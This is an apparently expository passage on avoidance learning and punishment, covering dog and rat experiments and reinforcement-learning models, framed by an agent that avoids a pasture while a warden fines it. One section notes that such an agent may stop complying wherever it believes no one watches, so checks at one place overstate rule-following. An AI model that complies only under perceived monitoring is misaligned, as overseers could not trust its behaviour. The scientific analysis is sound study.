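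After repeated failures, the individual waits longer and longer before trying again. While it rests, it becomes more confident that conditions have improved, because they have had time to change. Even so, when conditions were good and unlikely to change soon, 9% of individuals were resting at any given moment. Early success could make this worse, because an individual that had succeeded 20 times in a row concluded that conditions rarely change and took a few failures as a sign of a long bad spell. By the same logic, an agent that had grazed freely for years before the warden came might wait especially long after its first few fines.

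In this model the individual always tries again eventually, but other optimal agents may not. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* analyzes a monopolist that sets prices without knowing demand, which changes at random. Depending on how much the firm values future profits and how often demand changes, its best policy can be to experiment only moderately and eventually to stay within a limited set of actions permanently.

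The planner still chooses by the outcomes it expects, so this kind of persistence is not a habit in the strict sense. If it learned that the grass had improved and grazing was now worth 10, it would go in at once, because 10 minus the expected fine of 5 is more than 0. It would also return to the pasture if it had convincing evidence that the warden had left, so it has not come to value the rule either.

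## Why animals go on avoiding a shock that no longer comes

An animal in the two-chamber avoidance task faces much the same problem as the agent outside the pasture, except that it must act to stay safe. If the experimenter disconnects the shock, an animal that keeps jumping to the other chamber at the warning signal still experiences a signal, a jump and no shock, exactly as before.

### Dogs and rodents after the shocks stop

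The best-known case comes from Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953), who trained dogs to jump a barrier at a signal paired with a strong electric shock. They then turned off the shock but kept presenting the signal. According to Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, the dogs kept jumping for all 200 test trials without any change.

The experimenters also timed the dogs' bodily signs of fear, which the autonomic nervous system produces. About ten trials after the end of training, these signs appeared only after the dog had jumped. Most of the dogs kept jumping long after the signs had disappeared. But the fear returned when the experimenters prevented the dogs from jumping, as Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) note in *Avoidance learning*.

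Punishing an avoidance response is an unreliable way to stop it. Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) reviews experiments in which animals learned a response to avoid a shock, then received the same kind of shock for making that response. The response usually became stronger at first and sometimes weakened after several such shocks. Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished their running. Rats stopped sooner when the punishment differed from what they had learned to avoid. One possible reason is that a familiar shock is also evidence that the old danger is still there.

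Two hundred trials may be too few to show whether avoidance lasts forever. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) presents data from rodents that eventually stopped avoiding. At first the animals could not escape a shock that came about 10 seconds after a light. Then the experimenters switched off the shocks and, at the same time, made it possible to jump out of the shock compartment. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner after the light. They kept avoiding for many more trials, but the habit slowly decayed, and after 270 trials they were staying in the compartment past the time when the shock used to come.

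Those jumps prevented no shocks, because the shocks had already stopped. The animals still learned to jump, so they must be able to learn avoidance from the absence of an expected shock, even when their response did not cause that absence.

### Two-factor theory and the missing fear

Behaviorists of the early twentieth century were reluctant to explain a jump by the shock it prevented, since that would make an event that never happened the cause of behavior. Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory explained the jump by the relief from fear that follows it. First, by Pavlovian conditioning, the animal comes to fear the signal because shocks follow it. Second, jumping takes the animal away from the signal or turns it off, which reduces the fear and so rewards the jump. In Mowrer's view, the absence of the shock was just a by-product of escaping the signal.

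After the experimenters disconnected the shock, Solomon, Kamin and Wynne's dogs kept jumping for 200 trials, mostly with no visible fear. If relief from fear rewards the jump, the jumping should have faded, because fear of the signal should fade when no shock follows it, and without fear there is no relief. The timing was also a problem, because a jump that comes before the fear response cannot be rewarded by a reduction in that response.

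A defender of the theory could reply that a dog may be afraid without showing it. Melzack describes experiments in which surgery or drugs blocked the nerve fibers carrying signals from the autonomic system, and animals still learned to avoid. These results suggest that avoidance learning doesn't require bodily arousal, but they don't rule out fear that exists only in the brain. A defender could also add that a dog that jumps at once hears only the beginning of the signal, so its fear of the later part has no chance to fade.

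Other findings are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments in which animals readily learned an avoidance response that did not turn off the warning signal. Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no signal, although the passage of time might itself serve as a warning.

The idea of two separate learning processes has survived better than Mowrer's account of what rewards the jump. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* notes that there had been little evidence for two such systems, especially in people, and that they might learn at different rates.

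### What the critic and the actor learn

The actor-critic model keeps Mowrer's two processes but lets the second outlast the first. As Lloyd and Dayan (2016) explain in *Safety out of control*, the critic uses prediction errors to learn the value of each state, and the actor uses the same errors to adjust its preferences among actions. In a one-step version of the avoidance task, with r for the outcome of a trial and V for the critic's value of the signal, the prediction error is

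δ = r − V

The critic and the actor then make these changes:

V ← V + αδ

H(a) ← H(a) + ηδ

Here H(a) is the actor's preference for the action a that the animal just took, and η is the actor's learning rate. A strongly negative V corresponds to fear of the signal.

Suppose a shock is worth −5 and a jump to safety is worth 0. Early in training the animal cannot escape, so the critic learns that V is −5. When jumping becomes possible, the first successful jump brings 0 instead of the predicted −5, giving an error of +5. This error reinforces the jump because the outcome, though not good in itself, is better than expected. With α and η both at 0.1, V rises to −4.5 and the preference for jumping rises from 0 to 0.5.

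If the animal jumps on every trial from then on, the numbers develop as follows.

| Jumps so far | Value of the signal (critic) | Error at the next jump | Preference for jumping (actor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −4.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −1.74 | 1.74 | 3.26 |
| 40 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 4.93 |

Because the two learning rates are equal, the preference for jumping grows by exactly as much as the fear shrinks. After 40 jumps the critic correctly predicts that the signal will lead to safety, since the animal always jumps. The prediction error is close to zero, so the actor learns almost nothing more and keeps its preference for jumping. This matches the dogs, which jumped reliably while showing little fear.

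Disconnecting the shock makes no difference to an animal that always jumps. If its preferences were 5 for jumping and 0 for staying, and it chose by softmax with β = 1, it would stay on about one trial in 150. When it stays and no shock comes, the critic's prediction and the outcome are both 0, so there is no error to learn from. A Q-learner would learn from the same trial, because it stores a separate value of −5 for staying and the missing shock would produce an error of 5.

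This changes if jumping carries a penalty for effort. With a penalty of 0.1 per jump, the critic's value of the signal, V, settles at −0.1 and the preference for jumping at 4.9. An unshocked stay is then better than expected by 0.1, which raises the preference for staying by 0.01. It also raises V slightly, so the jumps that follow are slightly worse than expected, and together they lower the preference for jumping by 0.01. At that rate the animal needs about 245 unshocked stays before it is as likely to stay as to jump, which takes roughly 7,000 trials because it rarely stays. With a penalty of 1, a few hundred trials are enough. A Q-learner with a penalty of 0.1 would need only 38 unshocked stays to value staying above jumping.

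The same arithmetic helps explain why punished acts tend to recover faster than active avoidance extinguishes. When the pasture agent enters and finds no warden, it gains 1 from the grass, an error ten times as large as the one from saving the effort of a jump.

This one-step model wrongly predicts what happens when the experimenter blocks the jump. With V near 0, a blocked animal that receives no shock has no prediction error, so neither its fear nor its preference should change. But blocking brought the dogs' fear back and, as described below, can also reduce later avoidance.

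### Values that survive further along the chain

Moutoussis and colleagues describe a temporal-difference model that divides the time between the light and the shock into states. State 1 begins with the light, and the shock comes in state 6. The value of each state moves toward that of the next, as on the lane to the pasture. At each step the simulated animal can stay, which takes it to the next state, or jump to safety.

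While the animal cannot jump, the shock's negative value spreads back from state 6 to state 1. Once jumping is possible, the animal learns to jump from state 1, which soon loses most of its negative value because it now leads to safety. States 2 to 6 keep their negative values because the animal hardly ever reaches them. If the shock is then removed, an animal that jumps at once cannot find out that it is gone. This is the hot stove effect again, but here the animal can be calm when the signal starts and still hold a strongly negative value for the states a few seconds later.

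The model also explains the eventual decline. Animals respond imperfectly, and occasionally one jumps a little late, say from state 3. It receives no shock there, so the value of state 3 becomes less negative and the animal is more likely to wait that long again. Longer waits take it into later states, which lose their negative value in turn. The animal jumps later and later and finally stops jumping, as the rodents did.

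Splitting up the signal also solves the problem of the returning fear. In an example with two states, the onset of the signal has a value of 0 and the last moment before the expected shock has a value of −5. If α is 0.1 and the experimenter blocks every jump, the value of the onset falls at first because it leads to a state with a lower value. It reaches −1.94 after nine or ten trials, even without a shock. The value of the later state rises on every trial because no shock follows, and this eventually raises the value of the onset, to −0.71 after 30 trials and −0.14 after 50. On this account, a blocked animal should become more afraid of the signal before it becomes less afraid.

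### Safety as a reward

In the models so far, a jump is rewarding because its outcome is better than expected. Another possibility is that safety itself becomes rewarding. A safety signal is a stimulus that predicts the absence of a shock that would otherwise be likely. It might be the sight of the other compartment, or even the sensation of having jumped.

Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Rescorla and LoLordo in which dogs jumped a barrier at a tone associated with shock but held back at a tone associated with its absence. Safety signals can therefore inhibit avoidance. They may also reward it, since rats learn to press a bar faster when pressing gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. If safety signals are rewards, animals can learn to avoid shock even when the warning signal stays on after they respond, which Mowrer's theory had difficulty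 explaining.

Such signals could also keep fear from extinguishing. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the animal adds up the predictions of all the stimuli present. Suppose the warning signal predicts −5 and the safety signal +5. When both are present, the total prediction is 0. If no shock comes, that prediction is correct, so the animal learns nothing about either stimulus. The warning signal can therefore keep its full negative value through any number of successful jumps.

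But in that case the animal should still be afraid between the warning and its jump, before the safety signal appears. The dogs showed fewer signs of fear over time. Safety signals may therefore help explain how animals first learn to avoid the shock without explaining why the dogs calmly kept jumping.

### Expecting a shock that never gets its chance

According to Krypotos and colleagues, Seligman and Johnston's expectancy theory assumes that an animal prefers no shock to a shock and has learned to expect a shock if it stays and none if it jumps. This preference and the two expectations are enough to explain why the animal jumps, so the theory doesn't require a stored preference for jumping. After the experimenter turns off the shock, every jump confirms that jumping is safe but doesn't test the belief that staying is dangerous.

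The theory treats fear as a separate Pavlovian process, so fear can fade while the animal still expects a shock if it doesn't jump. Such an animal is planning with an outdated model, like the careful agent that stays out of the pasture because it still expects a fine. It may go on jumping for as long as an animal that acts from habit, so the two can look the same during extinction. A revaluation test could help tell them apart.

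A simple calculation shows why a jump is such poor evidence. Suppose the animal gives a probability of 0.1 to the possibility that the shocks have ended, and believes that if they have not, staying brings a shock nine times out of ten. If it stays once and receives no shock, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Suppose an animal used to be shocked on 90% of the trials when it stayed put, and it now assigns a probability of 0.1 to the shocks having stopped. Two stays without a shock raise that probability to about 0.92. A jump leaves it at 0.1, because no shock follows a jump whether or not the shocks have stopped. If shocks had originally come on only half of the stays, the animal would need seven unshocked stays instead of two to become more than 90% sure.

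Seligman and Johnston did not say how fear and expectation are related, so their theory has trouble explaining why fear returns when the experimenter blocks the jump. In Lovibond's later version, fear depends on whether the animal expects a shock. The animal stays calm while it can jump because it expects no shock, and becomes afraid when the jump is blocked because it now expects one. The temporal-difference model also predicts this, without giving the animal any explicit expectation, so the return of fear does not show which of these two accounts is right.

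Experiments with people offer some direct support for expectancy theory. De Houwer and colleagues taught participants that pressing one key would prevent a shock after picture A and another key would prevent it after picture B. In the final test, participants expected a shock more strongly when they could not press the key than when they could. However, the first key still lowered their expectation after picture A, even though the experimenters had also paired that key with shocks. Krypotos and colleagues see this as a partial problem for both expectancy theory and the safety-signal account, because the key by itself had come to predict a shock. People can report expectations without acting on them, so these ratings do not show what made the participants press.

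### Blocking the response

Response prevention, like the forced entries into the pasture, gives the animal the trials it would otherwise avoid. In Baum's experiments, it reduced later avoidance, as both expectancy theory and the temporal-difference model predict.

In the simulation that Moutoussis and colleagues describe, blocking the jump only had to make the values of the later states less negative, not restore every value to zero. The animal then sometimes stayed when it could jump again, so it could learn from its own experience, and avoidance continued to decline.

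A version of this procedure, exposure with response prevention, is a standard treatment for people. Patients gradually enter a situation they fear without doing what they normally do there to prevent harm. In England it is the first-line treatment for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists have often kept patients in the situation until their fear subsides, because two-factor theory implies that leaving while still afraid would reward escape. Something similar happens in the temporal-difference calculation above, where an animal released after ten blocked trials fears the signal more than it did when blocking began, and its next jump produces an error of nearly 2 that strengthens jumping. But in the clinical studies that Krypotos and colleagues cite, patients improved by similar amounts whether their fear was high or low when they stopped. Either relief does little to strengthen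 avoidance in these patients, or what they learn by staying outweighs its effect.

Forced exposure can also fail to change a person's mind. Someone who fears having a panic attack on a plane may be willing to fly if they carry anti-anxiety pills. After an uneventful flight, they can credit the pills and go on believing that flying without them is dangerous. They learn almost as little about the danger from the flight as an animal learns about the shock by jumping away.

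Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that avoidance may also persist because people treat a harmless outcome as a near miss and conclude that disaster almost happened. They propose this because ordinary avoidance does not seem to explain why anxiety disorders last or get worse. Someone who avoids perfectly gets no evidence about the danger, but people occasionally slip up. Each harmless slip should make a person who updates correctly a little less afraid, unless they ignore the possibility that the situation is safe. Near-miss learning remains a hypothesis, and the researchers outline experiments that could test it.

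Sometimes a person can get the missing evidence without entering the situation. One patient in their article avoided coffee shops because she believed everyone there dressed very well and people would mock her clothes. She stood outside one for an hour and noted what customers were wearing. Most were casually dressed, which gave her the courage to start going in. Unlike the participants who watched a partner approach cartoon bees, she had a specific belief to check and could see directly that it was wrong.

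### When avoidance does not last

Long persistence is far from universal. Solomon contrasts responses such as running and jumping with quick reflexes. When Schlosberg trained rats to avoid a shock by flexing a paw, they never succeeded on more than 30% of trials. Each success weakened the response, which returned for a few trials after new shocks. In Hunter's experiments with rats running in a circular maze, by contrast, successful avoidance led to more avoidance.

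Dogs show the same contrast. Brogden's dogs needed roughly 200 to 600 trials to learn to avoid the shock reliably by flexing a forepaw, while many dogs in a two-compartment box avoided it reliably after only 5 to 15 avoidance trials. Solomon notes that the faster-learned response also extinguished more slowly. A reflex flexion seems to behave like an ordinary Pavlovian response, which fades whenever the shock does not follow. The famous dogs jumped, so they probably show avoidance at its most persistent.

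To explain some of these differences, Robert Bolles proposed that evolution has prepared frightened animals to flee, freeze or fight, and that they need little or no reward to learn such responses. Krypotos and colleagues report that rats learn to avoid a shock much faster by running in a wheel than by rearing up in it. A response that fear produces directly may not depend on an actor's stored preference, and we cannot tell from the number of jumps how much of the behavior comes from each source.

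The strength of the shock should matter too. In the one-step actor-critic model, a shock of −10 instead of −5 doubles the final preference for jumping, and with β at 1 the animal would stay rather than jump on only about one trial in 22,000. Real animals are unlikely to follow this formula so exactly, and the same shock need not affect them all equally. Solomon cites a study in which albino rats were more resistant to punishment than hooded rats, and suggests that such strain differences may be one reason laboratories disagree about how long the effects of punishment last.

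## When and where a punished act comes back

A punished act still offers its old reward, so a rat is more likely to try a food lever again than the dogs were to stop jumping. But punished acts come back more readily in some places than in others, and a learner that keeps a single value for each act would not show this difference.

### Slaps, shocks and recovery

In the 1930s, B. F. Skinner built a lever that could slap a rat's paws when the rat pressed it. Two groups of four rats had learned to press the lever for occasional food. Skinner then stopped the food and watched both groups for two hours on each of two days. For one group, every press in the first ten minutes brought a slap. Those rats pressed much less for a while but later caught up, and by the end of the second day they had pressed about as often in total as the others.

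More slapping had a longer effect. Skinner slapped four other rats for every press during forty minutes of one session and throughout the next. They nearly stopped pressing, and they still pressed very little the day after, when pressing no longer brought a slap. Skinner thought they had made too few presses that day to lose their fear, which is the same problem that keeps the agent out of the pasture. Their pressing picked up again when the food returned.

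*Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) describes experiments from 1944 that used electric shock, a much stronger punishment. Two groups of rats trained for an hour, with a press earning food every four minutes, and a third group trained for five hours. Then the food stopped. For the next forty minutes, Estes shocked the five-hour group and one of the one-hour groups each time they pressed. Four daily sessions followed with neither food nor shock.

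With no food, the unpunished rats pressed less each day, as expected. The punished rats started at a lower rate but partly recovered. Those with one hour of training caught up with the unpunished rats, and those with five hours overtook them. The comparison with the five-hour rats is uneven, because the unpunished rats had only one hour of training and so less reason to keep pressing.

Estes later explained such recoveries by two expectations that fade separately, one of food and one of shock. The expectation of shock weakens the motivation to press, so that on trial n

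P(n) = C(n) × (1 − a(n))

where C(n) is the probability that an unpunished rat responds and a(n) is the strength of the expected shock, from 0 to 1. If an unpunished rat would respond with probability 0.6 and a is 0.75, the punished rat responds with probability 0.15. When the shocks stop, a falls toward 0 and P approaches C.

A rat that can press a lever whenever it likes can also stop pressing, and while it does, its expectations of food and punishment don't fade. This delays recovery. When the rat does return to the lever, it expects food more strongly than a rat that has kept pressing without getting food, so it may press more for a time. Estes predicted no such overshoot in a runway where each trial lasts until the rat responds.

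All these tests took place without food, so the rats were recovering an act that, unlike grazing in the unguarded pasture, no longer paid.

Recovery also depends on the severity of the punishment. Estes found that stronger shocks and longer periods of punishment suppressed pressing for longer, and that prolonged severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely. Solomon describes a similar progression as the shock rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only arouse the animal, somewhat stronger ones suppress the act temporarily, after which it recovers completely, and still stronger ones suppress it in a way that never fully lifts. In *Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (1962), hungry rats stopped pressing for food and did not resume for two weeks. Only one of the four started again when the experimenters withheld food for two or three days instead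 of one.

Azrin and Holz suggested another reason why pressing recovers when shocks stop. Estes's rats had received shocks only when food was unavailable, so the shocks may have signaled that pressing was useless, and that signal disappeared when the shocks stopped. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by shocking two groups of rats while the lever still delivered food, so that for them a shock did not mean that food had stopped. A third group received food without shocks. All three groups then went through three phases without food, with the shock on in some phases and off in others. Only the third group showed some evidence of using the shock as a signal. The other changes in pressing seemed to come from the introduction or removal of an unpleasant shock. Shahan and colleagues also dispute the old inference from Estes's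 results that punishment must work differently from reward because its effect is temporary. In their view, this inference wrongly assumes that reward directly strengthens an act.

### The same lever in another box

Bouton and Schepers trained rats to press a lever for food in one box, then gave them occasional shocks for pressing in a second box, where presses still earned food. The rats soon pressed much less in the second box, but they pressed again when they returned to the first. This return of a suppressed act outside the place where the animal learned to suppress it is called renewal. The rats also resumed pressing in a third box, where they had learned neither to press nor to hold back.

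Bouton and Schepers tested whether rats press less in B only because the shocks have made B frightening. They taught rats one response in A and another in B, then punished each response in the other box, so both boxes had a history of shocks. Each response still returned only in the box where the rats had first learned it, which shows that they had learned to withhold a particular act in a particular place.

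Bouton's laboratory later compared punishment with extinction directly. For six days, 32 rats pressed for food in box A. They then spent four days in box B, which had a different smell, wall pattern and floor. One group still earned food there, but about every 90 seconds a press also produced a half-second shock. Each rat in a second group also earned food, but received a shock whenever its partner in the first group did, regardless of what it was doing. A third group received neither food nor shocks.

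By the last of these days, the rats whose shocks did not depend on pressing were back at their trained rate, while the other two groups had almost stopped. In a final test without food or shocks, both of these groups pressed more in A than in B, by similar amounts. Punishment had suppressed pressing more than extinction had, but it was no better at preventing relapse in A.

*Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes the same pattern in rats that worked for alcohol or cocaine. But similar relapses can depend on different brain processes. Temporarily silencing the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, reduced the return to cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after punishment.

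The results from the groups with partners seem to contradict Estes's finding that shocks unrelated to pressing suppressed it much as punishment did. Estes had also sped up recovery by leaving punished rats in the box for two hours with the lever removed, which gave them time to lose their fear of the surroundings. The length of training may explain the difference. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes experiments suggesting that rats first become afraid of the lever and the box, and start to learn which act brings the shock only at the end of the first session. The rats in Estes's lever-removal experiment had been punished for only ten minutes, so most of what they had learned may have been fear.

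### Time and the return of food

An act can also return after a delay with no change of place, which is called spontaneous recovery. Bouton's laboratory trained another set of rats in a single box, punished or extinguished their pressing there, left them in their home cages for a week, and tested them again in the box without food or shocks. In the first minute of the test, the rats pressed more than they had in the last minute of the previous phase. The increase was similar after punishment and extinction.

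The two treatments had different effects in a third experiment, in which the rats could again earn food by pressing, without shocks, for three daily sessions. Rats that had undergone extinction resumed pressing much faster than they had first learned it, an effect called rapid reacquisition. Punished rats took it up only as fast as they had the first time. They had learned to hold back while food was available, so food did not signal that conditions had changed.

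The third test is most like the pasture after the warden leaves, because the place is the same and the act is rewarded but no longer punished. The rats' pressing returned only over days, even though they had known how to press all along. In a different box, much of their pressing returned within a ten-minute test that offered no food.

### What a single stored value cannot do

In these experiments, the original learning survives punishment, and what the animal learns from punishment is specific to where and when it was punished. A simple Q-learner has trouble producing either result because its update overwrites a single value.

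Suppose an agent learns to graze at pasture A, where nobody fines it, and then moves to pasture B, where a warden does. If it treats the two pastures as one state, the fines at B reduce its single estimate for grazing to −4, and it stays out of A as well. If it treats them as separate states, its estimate for A remains at 1 and it goes back to grazing there, but it would have learned nothing about B from grazing at A. The rats pressed the lever in B even though they had never seen one there before the punishment phase, so their training in A carried over to B. The effect of punishment in B did not carry over to A.

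Partial similarity between states does not solve the problem. In the linear network described earlier, learning at one pasture changes the estimate for the other in proportion to their similarity, ρ. Learning that grazing at A is worth 1 gives B an estimate of ρ. If fines then bring B down to −4, the estimate for A becomes

1 − ρ(4 + ρ)

With ρ at 0.9, the estimate for A is −3.41, and the agent avoids both pastures. The estimate stays above 0 only if ρ is below about 0.24, but then less than a quarter of what the agent first learned would have carried over to B. Such a network generalizes reward and punishment equally, whereas the rats generalized reward more widely than punishment.

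The forgetting rule can reproduce spontaneous recovery after punishment, because an estimate of −4 drifts upward while the animal is away. It cannot explain why rats pressed more in one box than in another on the same day, in tests about an hour and a half apart.

Brain recordings also suggest that the old learning survives. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which some neurons in the lateral amygdala keep responding to a warning signal after extinction has removed visible fear. When the fear returns, it seldom returns in full, which may mean that extinction erases part of the original memory. It could also mean that the newer learning suppresses part of the fear, and no agreed test can distinguish the two explanations.

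### Creating a new state

One way to repair the Q-learner is to let it create new states. In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed a model with two processes. One learns values in the usual way, while the other sorts what the agent perceives into situations. When outcomes are repeatedly worse than expected, the second process can classify the agent's situation as new and assign it separate values.

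An agent like this starts with one situation, "pasture", in which grazing is worth 1. When the fines begin, each entry produces an error of −5, and after several errors the agent creates a second situation, "pasture with fines". The value of grazing falls to −4 in the new situation and stays at 1 in the old one. If the agent then comes to a pasture that looks more like the ones before the fines, it uses the old value and walks in without having to relearn anything.

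In this model, the agent creates a new situation when an outcome is worse than expected. Entering the pasture without being fined is better than expected, so it would raise the value of grazing in the existing "pasture with fines" situation and gradually erase the record of the warden. To keep that record, the agent would also have to treat unexpectedly good outcomes as a sign of change.

### Asking whether the world has switched

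Latent-cause inference gives the agent a general way to make this decision. A latent cause is a hidden condition that produces what the agent observes, such as a warden being on duty. After each outcome, the agent compares how well each known cause explains it and considers whether a new cause may be at work. It then mainly updates what it has stored about the most probable cause. Dunsmoor and colleagues explain that this approach treats extinction as statistical reasoning about the causes of events and allows for both new learning and changes to old memories.

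The pasture needs only two causes: a warden on duty, who fines each entry with probability p, and no warden. The calculation is the same as for the animal that stays put and receives no shock. After n unfined entries,

odds that the warden has gone = prior odds × 1 / (1 − p)^n

When the warden fines every entry (p = 1), a single unfined entry proves that the warden has gone, but when p is 0.1, an unfined entry multiplies the odds that the warden has gone by only about 1.11.

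An agent should therefore take longer to recognize that enforcement has ended if it was intermittent, as with intermittent shock. The table compares four wardens who impose the same average fine of 5 per entry, so entering is worth −4 on average while a warden is on duty. The inferring agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the warden has gone and prefers to enter once that probability exceeds 0.8. The Q-learner starts with an estimate of −4 and uses α = 0.1.

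| Enforcement before it ended | Unfined entries needed by the Q-learner | Unfined entries needed by the inferring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 5 on every entry | 16 | 1 |
| Fine of 10 on one entry in two | 16 | 6 |
| Fine of 20 on one entry in four | 16 | 13 |
| Fine of 50 on one entry in ten | 16 | 35 |

If the size of the fine stays the same, the two agents respond in opposite directions. When a fine of 5 falls on half of all entries instead of all of them, the Q-learner's count drops from 16 to 9, while the inferring agent's rises from 1 to 4.

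Animals behave more like the inferring agent, at least with rewards. An act that earned food only occasionally usually persists longer once food stops than one that earned it every time, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Skinner reported that even a little periodic food produced more pressing during extinction than any amount of continuous food. Estes predicted that intermittent shocks would delay recovery from punishment because the expectation of shock would fade more slowly, but did not test this. The prediction fits the inference account, though Estes's theory explains the delay differently.

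Enforcement that fades gradually is hard to recognize as ended for a similar reason. Suppose the fine is 50 and the warden first catches every entry, then half of them, then one in ten, keeping each rate long enough for the agent to learn it. Each drop is small enough to look like the same warden working less hard, so the agent lowers its estimate of the catch rate instead of inferring that the warden has gone. When the fines stop, the agent needs 35 unfined entries, as the last row of the table shows. It would have needed only one if the warden had left while still catching every entry.

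Gradual fading should also leave less of the old fear to return. If the fines stop suddenly, the agent still has an intact memory of a warden who fines every entry, whereas if they taper off, it remembers a warden who rarely does. Dunsmoor and colleagues say it is still an open question how animals decide between changing an old memory and forming a new one.

### When the agent moves or the warden returns

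An agent that separates situations in this way may stop complying as soon as it reaches a pasture that no warden has ever watched, even if it has not violated the rule for years at the pasture where it was fined. The finding that rats pressed in a third box suggests that a completely unfamiliar place can have the same effect. Someone who checks compliance only at the gate where the warden used to stand could therefore badly overestimate how well the agent follows the rule elsewhere.

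Learning that enforcement has ended may be just as specific to one place. Dunsmoor and colleagues report that a signal can cause fear again when the animal meets it outside the place where that fear was extinguished. By analogy, an agent fined at two gates may learn that one is now safe and still avoid the other. If enforcement at the second gate was heavy, the agent may rarely go near enough to learn that it has ended there too.

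If the warden reappears, compliance can return much faster than the agent first learned it. A Q-learner with α at 0.1 whose estimate has recovered to 1 needs three fines of 5 before it again values staying out above entering. An agent that still remembers the warden needs only one, because one fine shows that the warden is back, and the agent can then reuse its old value of −4. Animals also relearn an extinguished fear quickly. Sometimes a shock without the signal is enough to make them fear the signal again, which is called reinstatement. These findings concern fear of signals, so they are only indirect evidence about punished acts.

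How the agent explains the missing fines also matters. Dunsmoor and colleagues point out that when a signal comes without the expected shock, an animal could conclude that the signal no longer predicts a shock, that it predicts one less reliably, or that something is preventing the shock for now. In the pasture, the corresponding beliefs are that the warden has left, has become careless, or is ill. Any of these could lead the agent to graze today, but an agent that believes the warden is ill has reason to stop as soon as it thinks the warden has recovered, even before it is fined again.

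## When planning agents stop complying, and when they do not

A belief about the warden affects behavior only if the agent uses it to choose. A planner does. Its model contains a probability p that a fine follows an entry, and each morning it calculates the value of entering as

1 − 5p

While the warden is on duty, p is 1 and entering is worth −4. If someone tells the planner that the warden has left for good, it sets p to 0, calculates that entering is now worth 1, and enters the next morning. The number and size of the fines it has paid make no difference. With a fine of 500, the value would go from −499 to 1 in a single calculation.

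With a fine of 5, the planner enters only if it assigns a probability above 80% to the report being true. At 70%, p is 0.3, entering is worth −0.5, and the planner stays out. It also needs a way to update its model from the report. Many artificial planners learn their models only from their own experience, so a message about the warden has no effect on them.

### What planning adds without news

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple planner that learns its model much as a Q-learner learns its values. After each step, it moves its predictions of the next state and the reward a fraction α of the way toward what it observed. If the planner starts with p, its predicted probability of a fine, at 1 and α is 0.1, n unfined entries reduce p to 0.9^n. Entering is worth more than staying out after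 16 such entries, exactly as for the Q-learner. However, the planner's initial forecast of −4 for entering discourages those entries. Even a planner that infers whether a warden is on duty needs at least one unfined entry.

Planning has an advantage when the agent must decide before it reaches the gate. When the pasture lay at the end of a one-way lane, the Q-learner needed 29 unfined entries before it valued entering the lane more than staying out. A planner needs 16, because it recalculates the value of the lane as soon as its prediction for the gate changes. If ten lanes lead to the same gate, a planner that has learned from one of them will use all ten, while the Q-learner needs at least 16 more walks down each of the other nine.

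### The revaluation test

A revaluation test changes how much an outcome is worth without changing how likely it is, so it can distinguish a planner that still expects a fine from a Q-learner with an outdated value.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of whether they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food. When both groups returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the group averse to the earned food pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of having been ill cannot explain the difference. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced, and a single cached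 value for pressing would not contain that information.

The food had to be withheld during the test. If pressing the lever had still delivered it, the rats would have experienced the food's lower value as a result of pressing, and even a cached value for pressing would have fallen.

An equivalent test for the pasture would be to announce that every fine will be refunded. A planner would go in even though it still expected the warden to fine it. A Q-learner would usually stay out until it had entered and been refunded enough times to correct its estimate.

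An animal that plans may still need to experience an outcome's new value before acting on it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, for sugar water. An injection then made some rats ill immediately after the session and others six hours later, too late to make them dislike the sugar water. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. That half performed the first action less than the rest.

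Balleine and colleagues conclude that an action further from the reward depends on a value for the outcome that the rat has to learn by consuming that outcome. If so, even a rat that predicts the outcome of its action relies on a stored value that can be out of date. A similar agent at the pasture might need to receive one refund before the announcement affected it.

People can also know that a reward has become worthless and keep paying for the chance to get it. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015), 90 participants played an online game in which they chose between pictures to win gold or silver coins worth 25 cents each. Every choice cost 1 cent. After 200 rounds, they saw a message that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. They then played 20 more rounds without seeing the results.

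Many participants stopped responding in the rounds that offered the worthless coin, but many others responded just as often for both coins. Most had clearly understood the message. When they could pick up coins directly from a display, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones.

Gillan and colleagues used the earlier rounds to estimate how much each person planned. Each choice led to one second picture 70% of the time and to a different one otherwise. After winning through the less likely picture, a model-free learner tends to repeat its choice, whereas a planner tends to switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarded picture. Participants who planned more also adjusted more when a coin lost its value, but the strength of their model-free learning did not predict how much they adjusted. A second experiment with 95 people gave the same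 result. These are correlations, but they suggest that people may persist because they plan too little rather than because their cached values are unusually strong.

### Which system is in control

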